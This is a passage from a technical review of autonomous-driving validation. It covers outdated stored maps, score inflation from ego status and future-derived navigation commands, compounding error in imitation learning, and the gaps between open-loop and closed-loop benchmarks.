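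They also compared four ways of making outdated maps for training: random noise, random deletions and shifts, scripted edits, and edits they made by hand. Overall scores ranged only from 71.5 to 77.7, but the networks behaved very differently. Those trained with noise made small corrections to the shapes of lines, and the one trained with scripted edits mostly altered lane markings. Only the network trained on hand-edited maps could follow complex changes to the road, although it was less stable than the others where nothing had changed.

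The most useful result for safety validation is that validating on hand-edited maps predicted performance on real changes much better than validating on scripted edits. When Wild and colleagues trained and validated a network on scripted edits, its accuracy at recognizing changes differed by 36.0 points between validation and the real test. With hand-edited maps, the difference was 3.5 points. The second network's validation score was therefore believable, although their networks recognized changes with an accuracy of only 64% to 71%, where guessing gives 50%.

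Researchers disagree on how a network should receive the map. Wild and colleagues gave the decoder the stored map as a separate input, alongside the camera features, and found that this handled large changes better than using the map as starting queries. Bateman and colleagues had tried something similar but dropped it because the network could not fit even a small set of training examples.

Researchers have since also scored changes separately in another part of the HD map, the layer of 3D points that a car can use for localization. *SceneEdited* (Lin, Chin and colleagues, 2025) adds and removes signs, buildings and overpasses to create more than 2,000 outdated versions of this layer, covering 73 km of driving. It scores the changed parts alone because they make up such a small portion of each scene.

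Their results also suggest that finding a change is easier than repairing the map. Lin and colleagues gave three networks the exact places where objects were missing and had them rebuild the objects from camera images. The typical error was about 11 m, partly because the networks could not line up the new objects with the old map. Removing objects that no longer existed was much more accurate, but a car can do this only where its cameras can see.

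### When is a map worse than none?

A simpler map gives a network less to copy, but the network can still depend on it too much. *NavMapFusion* (Monninger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an SD map containing only the lines of the roads from OpenStreetMap. Its network starts from random lines and refines them in several steps, using the SD map and the camera features at each step. With training and test roads kept separate, and at a range of 100 × 50 m, adding the map raised the score from 22.4 to 27.2 mAP.

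Once more than 70% of the map's road lines were missing at test time, the network did worse than it did without a map. A map of the wrong place also hurt performance. A version that scored 26.6 with the correct map scored 20.1 with the map of a random spot, possibly nowhere near a road. It scored only 17.8 with the map of another street in the dataset, probably because a plausible map is harder to reject.

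Monninger and colleagues made the network more robust by including maps of the wrong place in 10% of its training. It then scored 24.0 with a wrong map and 24.7 with the right one. This small difference suggests that the network had mostly learned to ignore the map. Both scores were higher than the 22.4 of the network without a map, but a map of the wrong street cannot supply information about the right one, so some of that improvement must come from the training itself. Deleting 10% of the road lines during training had a smaller downside. It made the network less sensitive to missing roads and only slightly worse when the map was complete.

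In one night scene, the SD map lacked a side road on the left, and the network missed the road too. Monninger and colleagues present this as a sign that the network relies too much on the map. The example is weak evidence, though, because the road was barely visible and the network without a map also missed it.

Training with a very incomplete map can also do harm. The version that Bateman and colleagues trained with 80% of the map elements deleted scored 60.7 on real changes, even though it received the whole 2020 map in the test. The version trained without any map elements scored 69.5 with the same map.

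### How one wrong map misleads several components

These studies score only the predicted map, but a stored map can also be used for localization, prediction and planning. For example, in *RTMap*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a map built from many cars' drives for localization, and intend the result to support prediction and planning.

Suppose a road authority has converted a three-lane approach to a junction into two wider lanes, and the stored map still shows three. The ego vehicle is driving straight on in the right-hand lane:

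1. **Localization** compares the lane lines that the cameras detect with those on the map. The two sets don't fit, and the closest match may place the car up to a lane away from its true position.
2. **Prediction** assigns the car on the left to the old left-turn lane. It expects that car to turn, when in fact it will go straight on.
3. **Planning** follows the centre of an old lane, which now runs across the new lane line, and leaves little room on the left because the other car should be turning away.

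With a correct prediction, the planner might have kept its distance. Instead the three components agree with one another, so a check that compares their outputs may find nothing wrong. (Localization that relies on buildings instead of paint would avoid the first mistake, but not the other two.)

Safety arguments often estimate how often two components both fail by multiplying their failure rates, which is correct only if the failures are independent. In an invented example, the map is wrong at 1 junction in 1,000. Prediction and planning each fail at 1 junction in 1,000 where the map is correct, and at half of the junctions where it is wrong. Each therefore fails at about 1.5 junctions in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives about 2 double failures per million junctions. But the map is wrong at 1,000 of those million junctions. Even if the components fail independently of each other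 there, both fail at about 250 of them, which is more than 100 times the estimate. The studies above don't measure how often a wrong map misleads several components, but any map error that affects both components will make the estimate too low.

An online mapping network can check the stored map, but not if it has learned to copy that map. Comparing its output with the stored map would then be comparing the map with itself. A network that never receives the stored map is a better check.

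Satellite images are another possible backup. *ReSMap* uses them partly because a camera failure doesn't affect them. They help less with an outdated map, because an image taken before the roadworks also shows the old lanes. *ReSMap* also assumes that the car knows its position accurately, so a localization error could affect both the satellite image and the HD map.

### Why use a stored map at all?

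Most roads stay the same for months. Even in Pittsburgh, more than 99% of the tiles kept their layout during the five-month count. On an unchanged road, the map can show the car what lies behind a lorry or beyond the range of its cameras. Du and colleagues argue that maps combined from many drives can enable higher levels of automation, including unprotected left turns, where the car crosses oncoming traffic without a dedicated signal.

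The benefit of an SD map grows with distance. In tests by Monninger and colleagues, it made no difference to the average score at 60 × 30 m (35.6 mAP with and without it). It improved the score by 19% at 100 × 50 m and by 57% at 150 × 75 m, although the score at the longest range was still only 9.6 mAP. Cameras capture the nearby road well enough, so the map mainly helps where they capture little.

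HD maps bring much larger measured gains. The network that Wild and colleagues used scored 39.4 mAP without a stored map and between 71.5 and 77.7 with one. These gains probably overstate the benefit, because both Wild's group and Sun's group made most of their outdated maps by editing the correct answer, so the unedited lines matched it exactly. A real map that another team surveyed in another year would differ slightly almost everywhere. The SD map gains are smaller but more trustworthy in this respect, because OpenStreetMap's contributors drew their roads independently of nuScenes.

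The evidence still favours stored maps for most trips, and even Bateman and colleagues conclude, despite their results, that having a map is much better than having none. Developers who compare designs by average score will therefore usually choose a design with a map. But that comparison includes very little evidence about changed roads, where the choice matters most for safety.

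## How do route inputs and the car's own motion inflate planning scores?

A network can score well without using its sensors by copying its stored map, and a planner can do much the same with three other inputs. The first is ego status, which is the car's current speed and acceleration, and sometimes its recent path. The second is the navigation command, such as "turn left" or "go straight". The third, which only some planners receive, is a target point, a map coordinate on the route ahead. A deployed car needs this kind of information, but many tests supply a better version than the car would have on the road, and some derive it from what the human driver did next.

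### Planning without cameras

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, AD-MLP, to predict a car's path over the next 3 seconds without cameras, lidar or a map. Its only input is 21 numbers that encode the car's position and heading in four recent frames, its velocity, its acceleration and a navigation command.

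The two usual open-loop measures are L2 error, the distance between planned and recorded positions, and collision rate, the share of planned paths that would hit another road user. AD-MLP had an average L2 error of 0.29 m, lower than those of two leading camera-based planners, VAD (0.37 m) and UniAD (1.03 m). Its collision rate of 0.19% was between VAD's 0.14% and UniAD's 0.31%, and differed from VAD's by only two or three of the 4,819 samples.

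AD-MLP takes the car's recent path as an input. That path comes from a human driver, so it may reveal too much about the path AD-MLP has to predict. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore removed this input and called the resulting planner Ego-MLP. They also measured how often planned paths cross a kerb, and scored all the planners with the same code.

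| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | L2 error | Collisions | Kerb crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | no | yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

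UniAD and VAD matched Ego-MLP only when they also received ego status, which includes the car's speed. The official versions of both already used it in the perception stage, but earlier comparisons did not account for this. Some apparent differences between planners therefore came from whether they had access to the car's speed.

Straight driving explains most of the inflation in planning scores. It makes up 73.9% of nuScenes, and 87% of the evaluation samples carry the command "go straight". When a car drives straight at a steady speed, its speed nearly determines where it will be in 3 seconds, whatever the cameras show. Even a rule that always continues straight at the current speed had a lower L2 error than UniAD or VAD without ego status.

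This mix of scenes can also lead developers to reject a useful component. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to predict the road layout as well, its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Its rate in straight driving rose from 0.40% to 0.91%, and the average got worse because most of the scenes are straight driving.

Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP an impractical toy, and its results when it drives in simulation support that description. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) reports that AD-MLP has a success rate of 0% on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, compared with 15% for VAD and 16% for UniAD. Open-loop testing only partly explains the earlier result, because AD-MLP also does badly in open loop on Bench2Drive's more varied scenes. *Unveiling the Surprising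 Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an L2 error there of 3.64 m for AD-MLP and 0.73 m for UniAD.

### Braking that has already begun

Ego status can also contain the human driver's reaction to the scene. If the driver saw a pedestrian half a second ago and has started to brake, a planner can use the recorded deceleration to keep braking without detecting the pedestrian.

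Newer benchmarks have not removed this problem. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that simulates each planned path for 4 seconds while the other traffic follows the recording. Its main measure, the PDM score, is

PDM = NC × DAC × (5 · TTC + 5 · EP + 2 · C) / 12

NC measures whether the planner avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps a safe time to collision, EP its progress along the route, and C its comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the final score by 100. A planner that leaves the drivable area scores zero, even if it drives smoothly.

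*Driving on Memory* (2026) reports a score of 66.4 for a small network that receives only ego status, compared with 83.4 for UniAD. A stronger network without cameras came close to some camera-based planners. According to the paper, a planner can get most of the NAVSIM score from ego status and static information, without any information about current traffic. In some scenes, the planner avoided the vehicle ahead partly because the initial ego status already indicated braking.

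### Blank cameras and false speeds

Li and colleagues tested which inputs VAD depended on by replacing all its camera images with blank ones. VAD could no longer detect anything, yet its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. The collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, so the cameras did contribute something. But halving the speed input, with the images intact, raised the L2 error to 3.19 m.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, tried to reduce this dependence with a planner called AdaptiveAD. One branch plans from the scene without ego status, another uses ego status, and a third component combines their plans. The table shows the results when they set the speed input to zero in a moving car.

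| Planner | nuScenes L2 error | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, correct speed | 0.61 m | 81.2 | 44.4 |
| VAD, speed set to zero | 5.54 m | 51.5 | 14.6 |
| AdaptiveAD, correct speed | 0.47 m | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| AdaptiveAD, speed set to zero | 4.08 m | 61.4 | 19.9 |

Tang and colleagues describe AdaptiveAD as markedly more resilient than VAD. Its L2 error was lower, but both planners' errors grew about ninefold. The error of *CausalVAD* (2026), another modified version of VAD, rose by a similar factor, from 0.54 to 4.80 m. AdaptiveAD's advantage is clearer on Bench2Drive, where it kept 40% of its driving score and VAD kept 33%.

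Any planner that uses the speed input will plan badly if it reads zero at 50 km/h, so large errors under a false speed do not necessarily indicate a design fault. Real speed sensors also rarely fail that completely. Blank cameras are a better test of whether a planner uses the scene, but false speeds can still show whether a system can detect a conflict between its sensors. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that vision-language models, which process images and text together, mostly cannot detect such conflicts. Given a false speed, they did worse than random guessing at classifying the car's current and future speed.

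### A command taken from the future

nuScenes does not record what a navigation program would have told the driver, so researchers work out the command from the path the driver later took. Under the rule that Zhai and colleagues used, the command is "turn left" if the car moves more than 2 m to the left within the next 3 seconds, "turn right" if it moves that far to the right, and "go straight" otherwise. The planner's task is to predict the same 3 seconds.

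Suppose a driver waits at a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic. When a gap appears, the driver accelerates at 2 m/s² along a curve with a 12 m radius. After about 2.65 seconds, the car has travelled about 7 m and moved 2 m sideways. The rule uses the car's motion over the next 3 seconds, so the command changes to "turn left" about a third of a second before the car starts moving.

| Moment | Command in the dataset | Command from a navigation program |
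|---|---|---|
| Driver approaches and stops | go straight | turn left |
| Driver waits for a gap | go straight | turn left |
| Just before the car pulls away | turn left | turn left |
| Car is turning | turn left | turn left |

The command in the dataset therefore depends on when the driver found a gap. A planner could learn to wait while the command is "go straight" and pull away when it changes to "turn left", and its plans would match the recording even if it never detected oncoming cars. On the road, "turn left" would already be active when the car arrived, so the same planner might pull out in front of traffic. This example is hypothetical, and a planner's other inputs might prevent the mistake, but a test that uses the recorded commands would not reveal it.

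The rule also reveals the shape of the road. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 30 m in 3 seconds. On a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 200 m, it moves about 2.25 m sideways, so the command is "turn left" even though there is no junction. Adding the command reduced AD-MLP's L2 error from 0.35 to 0.29 m. Some of that reduction is legitimate, because a planner needs to know which exit to take, but this experiment cannot separate that part from the effect of the leaked information.

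A real navigation program may also issue a command early, late or wrongly:

- **Early:** "turn left" may come 200 m before the junction. A planner that has only encountered the command just before a turn may take an earlier side road.
- **Late:** the command may come after the car has passed the last safe place to change lanes. The planner should then continue and wait for a new route, but in the recordings the driver always made the turn.
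- **Wrong:** the command may direct the car into a closed road or against the traffic. Hua and colleagues gave a planner called TransFuser the command "turn right" at a roundabout where the human driver had gone left, and it planned a right turn against the flow.

Researchers still derive commands from the path the vehicle later drove. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset of 4,021 rare and difficult scenes, bases its commands on the vehicle's route over the next 10 seconds. These commands reveal less about the vehicle's future path than those from the 2 m rule, because they mark only which branch it took at places such as junctions and motorway exits, and leave out lane changes and swerves around obstacles. However, they still never conflict with what the vehicle went on to do.

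### Do planners follow the command?

Some planners hardly use the command, even though it can contain part of the answer. Hua and colleagues varied TransFuser's command on NAVSIM while keeping the training settings the same. TransFuser scored 84.0 with the original commands, 84.4 with none and 84.7 with random ones.

*Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for inflated planning scores. First, NAVSIM has only one command per scene, the one the human driver carried out, so a planner can often predict the turn from the scene alone. Second, the PDM score doesn't directly measure whether the car takes the commanded exit, and its progress term gives partial credit to paths that leave the route.

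Wu and colleagues took 14,918 NAVSIM scenes near junctions and added every other command the road layout allowed. They counted how often the planned path ended on the commanded route, before and after adding such scenes to the training data.

| Planner | Commands followed, before | Commands followed, after | PDM score, before | PDM score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 67.5% | 81.5% | 83.4 | 72.6 |
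| Hydra-MDP | 69.6% | 74.8% | 91.4 | 88.3 |
| NaviHydra (their own) | 73.9% | 87.6% | 91.4 | 88.0 |

The figures before the extra training probably understate the problem, because 1,512 of the 3,531 test commands are the original ones. On the ordinary NAVSIM test, versions of NaviHydra followed about 98% of commands. If Hydra-MDP followed the original commands at the same rate here, it followed only about 48% of the new ones.

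However, some of these failures to follow commands may have been sensible. The junctions were at most about 2 seconds away, and a car in the left-turn lane should not follow a sudden command to turn right. The drop in PDM scores supports this, since the planners followed more commands after the extra training but drove less safely, especially TransFuser. A good test would therefore also include commands that the planner should not follow.

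More detailed directions seem to raise scores. Hua and colleagues raised TransFuser's NAVSIM score from 84.0 to 85.5 by replacing the command with points along the road ahead and turn-by-turn instructions that include distances and times. Their own planner scored 86.1 with the ordinary command and 88.2 with four points 10 m apart plus the instructions. They added noise to the points to imitate localization errors. However, they calculated the duration of the current manoeuvre partly from the recorded future path, so some of the gain may come from another leak.

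### Steering toward a point on the map

Planners in CARLA usually receive target points, which lie in the centre of the lane and are about 30 m apart on average. Many of these planners have no HD map, but each target point gives them a small part of the information in one.

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained TransFuser once with target points and once with plain commands, then tested both versions in two simulated towns excluded from training. The version with target points completed 84% of the route on average, compared with 56% for the version with commands. The first version never left its route, while the second left it 0.86 times per kilometre.

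To find out why, they forced the car out of its lane. The planned path then bent toward the nearest target point, even though the situation was unlike anything in training. The expert driver in the training data always passes through the target points, so steering toward them is an easy rule to learn. Following this rule also brings the car back to the lane centre every 30 m or so, which stops small steering errors from accumulating.

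The same rule fails when the next point lies beyond a bend. If the car is 15 m before a right-angled corner and the point is 15 m past it, a straight line between them passes more than 10 m inside the corner. Jaeger and colleagues recorded cases in which TransFuser and another planner, TCP, cut a turn and drove into the opposing lane. In TransFuser's case, the network predicted the road layout quite accurately, but its planned path did not follow it.

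They suspected the step that connects perception to planning. TransFuser averages its grid of scene features into a single list of numbers, which discards most of the information about where things are. The target point, with its exact coordinates, then has too much influence. They replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, which can use features from specific places in the grid. They also added training images from a randomly shifted and rotated camera, along with the correct path from each new position.

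| Version | Route completed | Driving score | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 56% | 32 | – |
| Commands, shifted images | 54% | 35 | – |
| Target points | 84% | 39 | 1.04 |
| Target points, transformer decoder | 93% | 43 | 0.55 |
| Target points, transformer decoder, shifted images | 90% | 49 | 0.10 |

The driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions. It varied by up to 9 points between training runs, so the increase from 39 to 43 could be due to chance. The drop in collisions with poles and other fixed objects, from 1.04 to 0.10 per kilometre, is more convincing.

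The remedy reduced the dependence on target points but did not end it. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) studied TransFuser++, the improved planner from this work. When the target point was in an adjacent lane or inside an obstacle, the car steered sharply toward it and ignored other traffic. When the point was in an unusual position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planner failed to produce a coherent path. These failures occurred even in clear weather and light traffic.

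Nguyen and colleagues attributed them partly to a small component late in the network that adjusted the path using the target point. They removed it and fed the point in earlier, alongside the scene features, which raised the driving score on Bench2Drive from 84.9 to 87.3. Supplying the previous, current and next target points instead of one raised the score to 89.3. Zimmerlin and colleagues had tried a second target point a year earlier and found no benefit, so the way the network receives the points probably matters as well as their number.

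After these changes the car left its route more often, because it no longer steered back to the next target point. That behavior had hidden its steering errors. Jaeger and colleagues also warn that real target points may not be mapped as accurately as CARLA's. If a road authority has moved a lane, an outdated target point could lie in oncoming traffic.

### But a deployed car does have a route

A real car knows its speed and has a route, so a planner should use both. Li and colleagues agree, and say they don't oppose using ego status. Cameras are a poor substitute for a speed sensor, and no camera image shows which exit the passenger wants. Removing these inputs would make the test less like deployment.

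It is reasonable to give a planner the car's speed, recent path and route commands, but these inputs can still inflate its scores on recorded drives. The recorded speed and path come from a human who is driving well and has already reacted to hazards, whereas in use they result from the planner's own earlier decisions, whose errors can build up. Recorded commands also always match what the driver did next, while real ones come from a navigation program that cannot predict when a gap in traffic will appear.

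A fairer test would take the route from a navigation program before the drive begins and keep the program's timing and mistakes. *Online Navigation Refinement* (2025) lists GPS errors, sensor noise and update delays as common faults in navigation maps, and imitates them by shifting the whole map, distorting individual roads and deleting up to 30% of them. Testers could add similar errors to target points.

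Closed-loop testing solves only part of the problem. It makes the car's speed and recent path depend on the planner, but Jaeger and colleagues' planners still benefited from perfect target points in closed loop.

Comparing a planner with a baseline that uses no cameras, such as Ego-MLP, is an easy additional check. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports that researchers still evaluate end-to-end planners mainly by L2 error and collision rate on nuScenes. If a planner scores about the same as Ego-MLP on that test, there is almost no evidence from the test that the planner can respond to what is on the road.

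## Why does a planner's own driving change what it meets?

A planner's own actions determine its next input on the road, unlike in an open-loop test. If it steers 10 cm too far left, the next camera image comes from 10 cm further left, and the next plan has to start there. Consecutive driving states are therefore not statistically independent.

This causes trouble for imitation learning, in which developers train a planner to copy an expert, usually a human driver. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that developers usually treat the training and test data as i.i.d., although the trained planner influences its own test inputs. After a mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went. The planner has no examples to copy there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which can take it further away. Researchers call this compounding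 error.

### How much can small mistakes cost?

Ross and Bagnell derived an upper bound on the damage. Suppose a drive has T steps (the first section used T for the average test loss), and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. In the states the expert visits, the planner makes a mistake (acts differently from the expert) at a fraction e of the steps.

1. Until its first mistake, the planner acts exactly like the expert, so it visits only states that the expert would visit. Its error rate there is e.
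2. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most T × e.
3. After a mistake, the car may be in unfamiliar states, where a low e guarantees nothing. At worst every step then costs 1, which adds up to at most T.
4. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives an expected extra cost, compared with the expert, of at most T²e.

If a mistake had no effect on later steps, it would add a penalty of at most 1, and the expected extra penalty would be at most T × e. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, which is 10 seconds of driving at ten decisions per second, the expected extra penalty is at most 0.1 without compounding and 10 with it. Over 20 seconds, the first bound doubles to 0.2 and the second quadruples to 40.

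The figure of 10 is a worst case, in which the mistake comes at the start and the car never recovers. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the bound is about 5. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes problems in which the cost does grow with T², but it also gives a smaller bound for mistakes that an expert could correct. If a single mistake adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the total extra cost is at most u × T × e. On a wide, empty road u is small, because a driver can steer back within a second or two. In this bound, however, e is the error rate in the states that the planner itself reaches, and recorded drives contain few of those.

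The two error rates can differ a lot. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured both for a recent planner called garage by checking where it planned to be 2 seconds later. When they placed it at a human driver's recorded positions inside junctions, its planned position was outside a 1 m corridor around the human's path in 2–3% of frames. When garage drove by itself, the share was 12%.

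Steering errors may be worse than the bound suggests, because steering is continuous. A planner's steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, so the planner makes many tiny deviations instead of a few clear mistakes. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that longer demonstrations don't prevent this. If a deviation of 1 cm grew by 5% per step, it would reach 1.3 m after 100 steps. This too is a worst case. Anything that pulls the car back to its lane, such as the target points in the previous section, stops the growth.

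### Learning from the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert drives first, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner drives, and the expert supplies the correct action for every state it reaches. Developers add these corrections to the earlier data, retrain the learner on everything, and repeat. With enough rounds, the expected number of mistakes for at least one of the resulting planners grows in proportion to T rather than T².

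"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger, which also trains the learner on human corrections to its own driving, in a racing game with a floating track that karts can fall off. A learner trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the learner almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never did after fifteen.

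A human expert is hard to use on this scale because they must repeatedly say how to steer a car that someone else is driving. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) rules the method out for large driving datasets for this reason. Researchers now mostly use a software expert that can read the exact positions of all road users in a simulator. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) uses no expert. It lets a prediction model drift along its own path, then trains the model to return to the recorded path.

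### What a recorded drive leaves out

Validation has the same problem as training. A log contains only the states its driver reached, whether that driver was a human or an older planner. If the human never drifted toward the kerb, the log has no frames to show how the new planner would steer away from it. More logs from the same driver add very few such frames.

Closed-loop simulation lets the new planner reach the states its own driving leads to, but someone has to decide how the other road users behave. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used benchmark based on about 1,500 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Besides an open-loop test, it has a non-reactive closed-loop test, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements, and a reactive one, in which software drives the other vehicles.

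In log replay, other drivers repeat their recorded movements, which can make a planner look worse or better than it is. If the planner brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind may drive into it, because the recorded driver had no reason to slow down. If the planner pulls out into a gap that another driver was about to close, the simulation may show a crash that the other driver would have avoided. The planner can also look better than it is, because replayed drivers never swerve or brake suddenly in response to its odd behaviour, so it does not have to deal with the consequences.

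Reactive traffic can also be unrealistic. In nuPlan, reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues found these vehicles unrealistically passive and replayed vehicles excessively aggressive (*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2023).

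### PDM-Open and PDM-Closed

Dauner and colleagues built two planners that show how far open-loop and closed-loop scores can diverge. The planners and NAVSIM's PDM score are named after the Predictive Driver Model (PDM).

PDM-Open is a small network that predicts the car's path for the next 8 seconds. It receives the centre line of the route and the car's own motion over the last 2 seconds, but no information about other road users. PDM-Closed uses rules instead of learning. It combines five target speeds with three sideways positions to make 15 possible paths, and simulates each for 4 seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current speed and direction. It picks the path with the best score for safety, progress and comfort, but brakes hard if that path would lead to a collision within 2 seconds.

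The table shows their scores out of 100 on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

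PDM-Open has the best open-loop score of any planner in the study, although it would not respond to a car stopped in front of it. In closed loop, it can fail even on an empty road. In one scenario, it was extrapolating its own small errors within half a second and eventually left the road. PDM-Closed has a poor open-loop score because it often chooses a different lane or speed from the human driver, though its choice may be just as safe.

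PDM-Hybrid uses PDM-Closed's path for the first 2 seconds of a plan and adds learned corrections to the rest. nuPlan's controller follows only those first 2 seconds, so the two planners drive identically, even though the corrections doubled the open-loop score.

The closed-loop scores also reflect factors other than driving ability. PDM-Closed chooses its path with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's scoring, receives the exact positions of other road users, and cannot change lanes. The human's score falls from 94 to 80 in reactive traffic, presumably because the vehicles the human was responding to now move differently.

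### Do newer open-loop scores work better?

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop results with driving scores on Bench2Drive, the set of short simulated routes from the previous section. L2 error had no significant correlation with the driving score across seven planners. The PDM score was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners (1 would mean identical rankings).

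That is a real improvement, but eight planners is a small sample, and the collision part of the PDM score had a rank correlation of only 0.45. One reason is that all eight planners avoided at-fault collisions in at least about 98% of NAVSIM scenes, so their collision scores barely differ. One planner, SafeDrive, had the best collision score but only the fifth-best driving score, because Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving.

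An average score can also hide a basic weakness. Gao and colleagues had planners drive 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets photorealistically. On NAVSIM, four of these planners made acceptable plans for 86–95% of turns. When they had to drive the turns, they passed 9–68%, depending on the planner and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

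Few of the failures involved other traffic. Most often the car left the road or hit something beside it, seemingly because the planner corrected small heading errors too little. Gao and colleagues took turns that three planners normally passed and rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction. The planners then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns, depending on the planner, but only when the car was rotated in one direction. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. In failed turns, they also rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, usually by less than 2°. About half of these turns then succeeded, compared with 3 of 71 when the direction of the plan's rotation was chosen at random. NAVSIM cannot reveal this weakness because its test frames come from positions on or near the human driver's path.

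Closed-loop tests can still reward a planner that barely perceives the road. *Driving on Memory* reports that planners without cameras fell much further behind a camera-based one once they controlled the car, partly because their ego status no longer came from a human driver. But in a simulator with little interaction between vehicles, a planner without cameras scored 32.2%, close to the camera-based version's 36.4%.

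### How a fleet selects its own data

A company that tests cars on public roads also collects data that depend on its planner. First, someone chooses the routes. The *nuPlan* paper mentions a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft with 1,118 hours of driving, all on one 6.8-mile (11 km) route, so it includes a lot of traffic but very few junctions.

Developers may also keep the cars away from streets where an earlier release did badly. This is sensible for safety, but it leaves almost no data in the logs for judging whether the next release can handle those streets. A low failure rate in the logs then reflects driving on streets that the old planner could already handle.

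Human takeovers remove another kind of data. When a safety driver takes control, the log records what the human did next, but not what the planner would have done. In a hypothetical example, a planner meets 1,000 difficult situations and would crash in 20 of them without intervention. Safety drivers take over in 100 of the situations, including 18 of those 20. The log then contains two crashes and 100 takeovers. Counting only the crashes gives a failure rate of 0.2%, and also counting every takeover as a failure gives 10.2%. The true rate is 2%, which cannot be calculated from the log alone.

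*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) collected simulation data in two separate runs. A software expert took over from the planner only after a collision or another violation in the first run, and shortly before a collision became unavoidable in the second. The runs were separate because an early takeover changes everything that happens afterwards and can hide failures that the planner would otherwise have had. A fleet on public roads cannot deliberately let collisions happen, so its developers have to simulate what would have happened without the takeover, again with assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted.

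Each new release changes which situations the planner meets. If it handles left turns better, safety drivers take over less often and the developers may open more streets to it, so it meets turns that no earlier release attempted. If it keeps a longer gap to the car ahead, more drivers may cut in, which is rare in the old logs. Logs from the previous release therefore become less representative of what the planner meets as soon as the developers install the new one.

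### Training on failures

Several recent methods train a planner in states that it reaches through its own driving. In *Validity Learning on Failures*, Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024) let an imitation-trained planner drive through short recorded scenarios, with the other vehicles repeating their recorded movements (log replay), and saved the scenarios in which it failed. No expert had driven from the states it reached there, so it had no expert path to copy. But because the other vehicles' movements were known, a program could check which of the planner's candidate paths stayed on the road, obeyed the rules and avoided a collision. Training then made the planner more likely to choose a valid path.

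A control version used the same training method but only the expert's drives. It succeeded on 49.2% of Bench2Drive routes, compared with 48.7% for plain imitation and 72.3% for the version trained on failures. The gain therefore came from the failure states, not the new training objective. The imitation loss of the version trained on failures, which measures how well it copies the expert, got worse even as its success rate rose, so an open-loop test might have led the developers to reject the better planner.

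Zhong and colleagues found a similar gap in the training data of SimLingo, a camera-based planner. The data contained hardly any near-collisions, but SimLingo often got into them when it drove, and collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes. After SimLingo was trained with RoG-DAgger, its success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 67.3% to 73.5%. On routes about ten times as long, where errors have more time to build up, its driving score rose from 22 to 44. It also succeeded more often in altered scenarios, which a later section covers.

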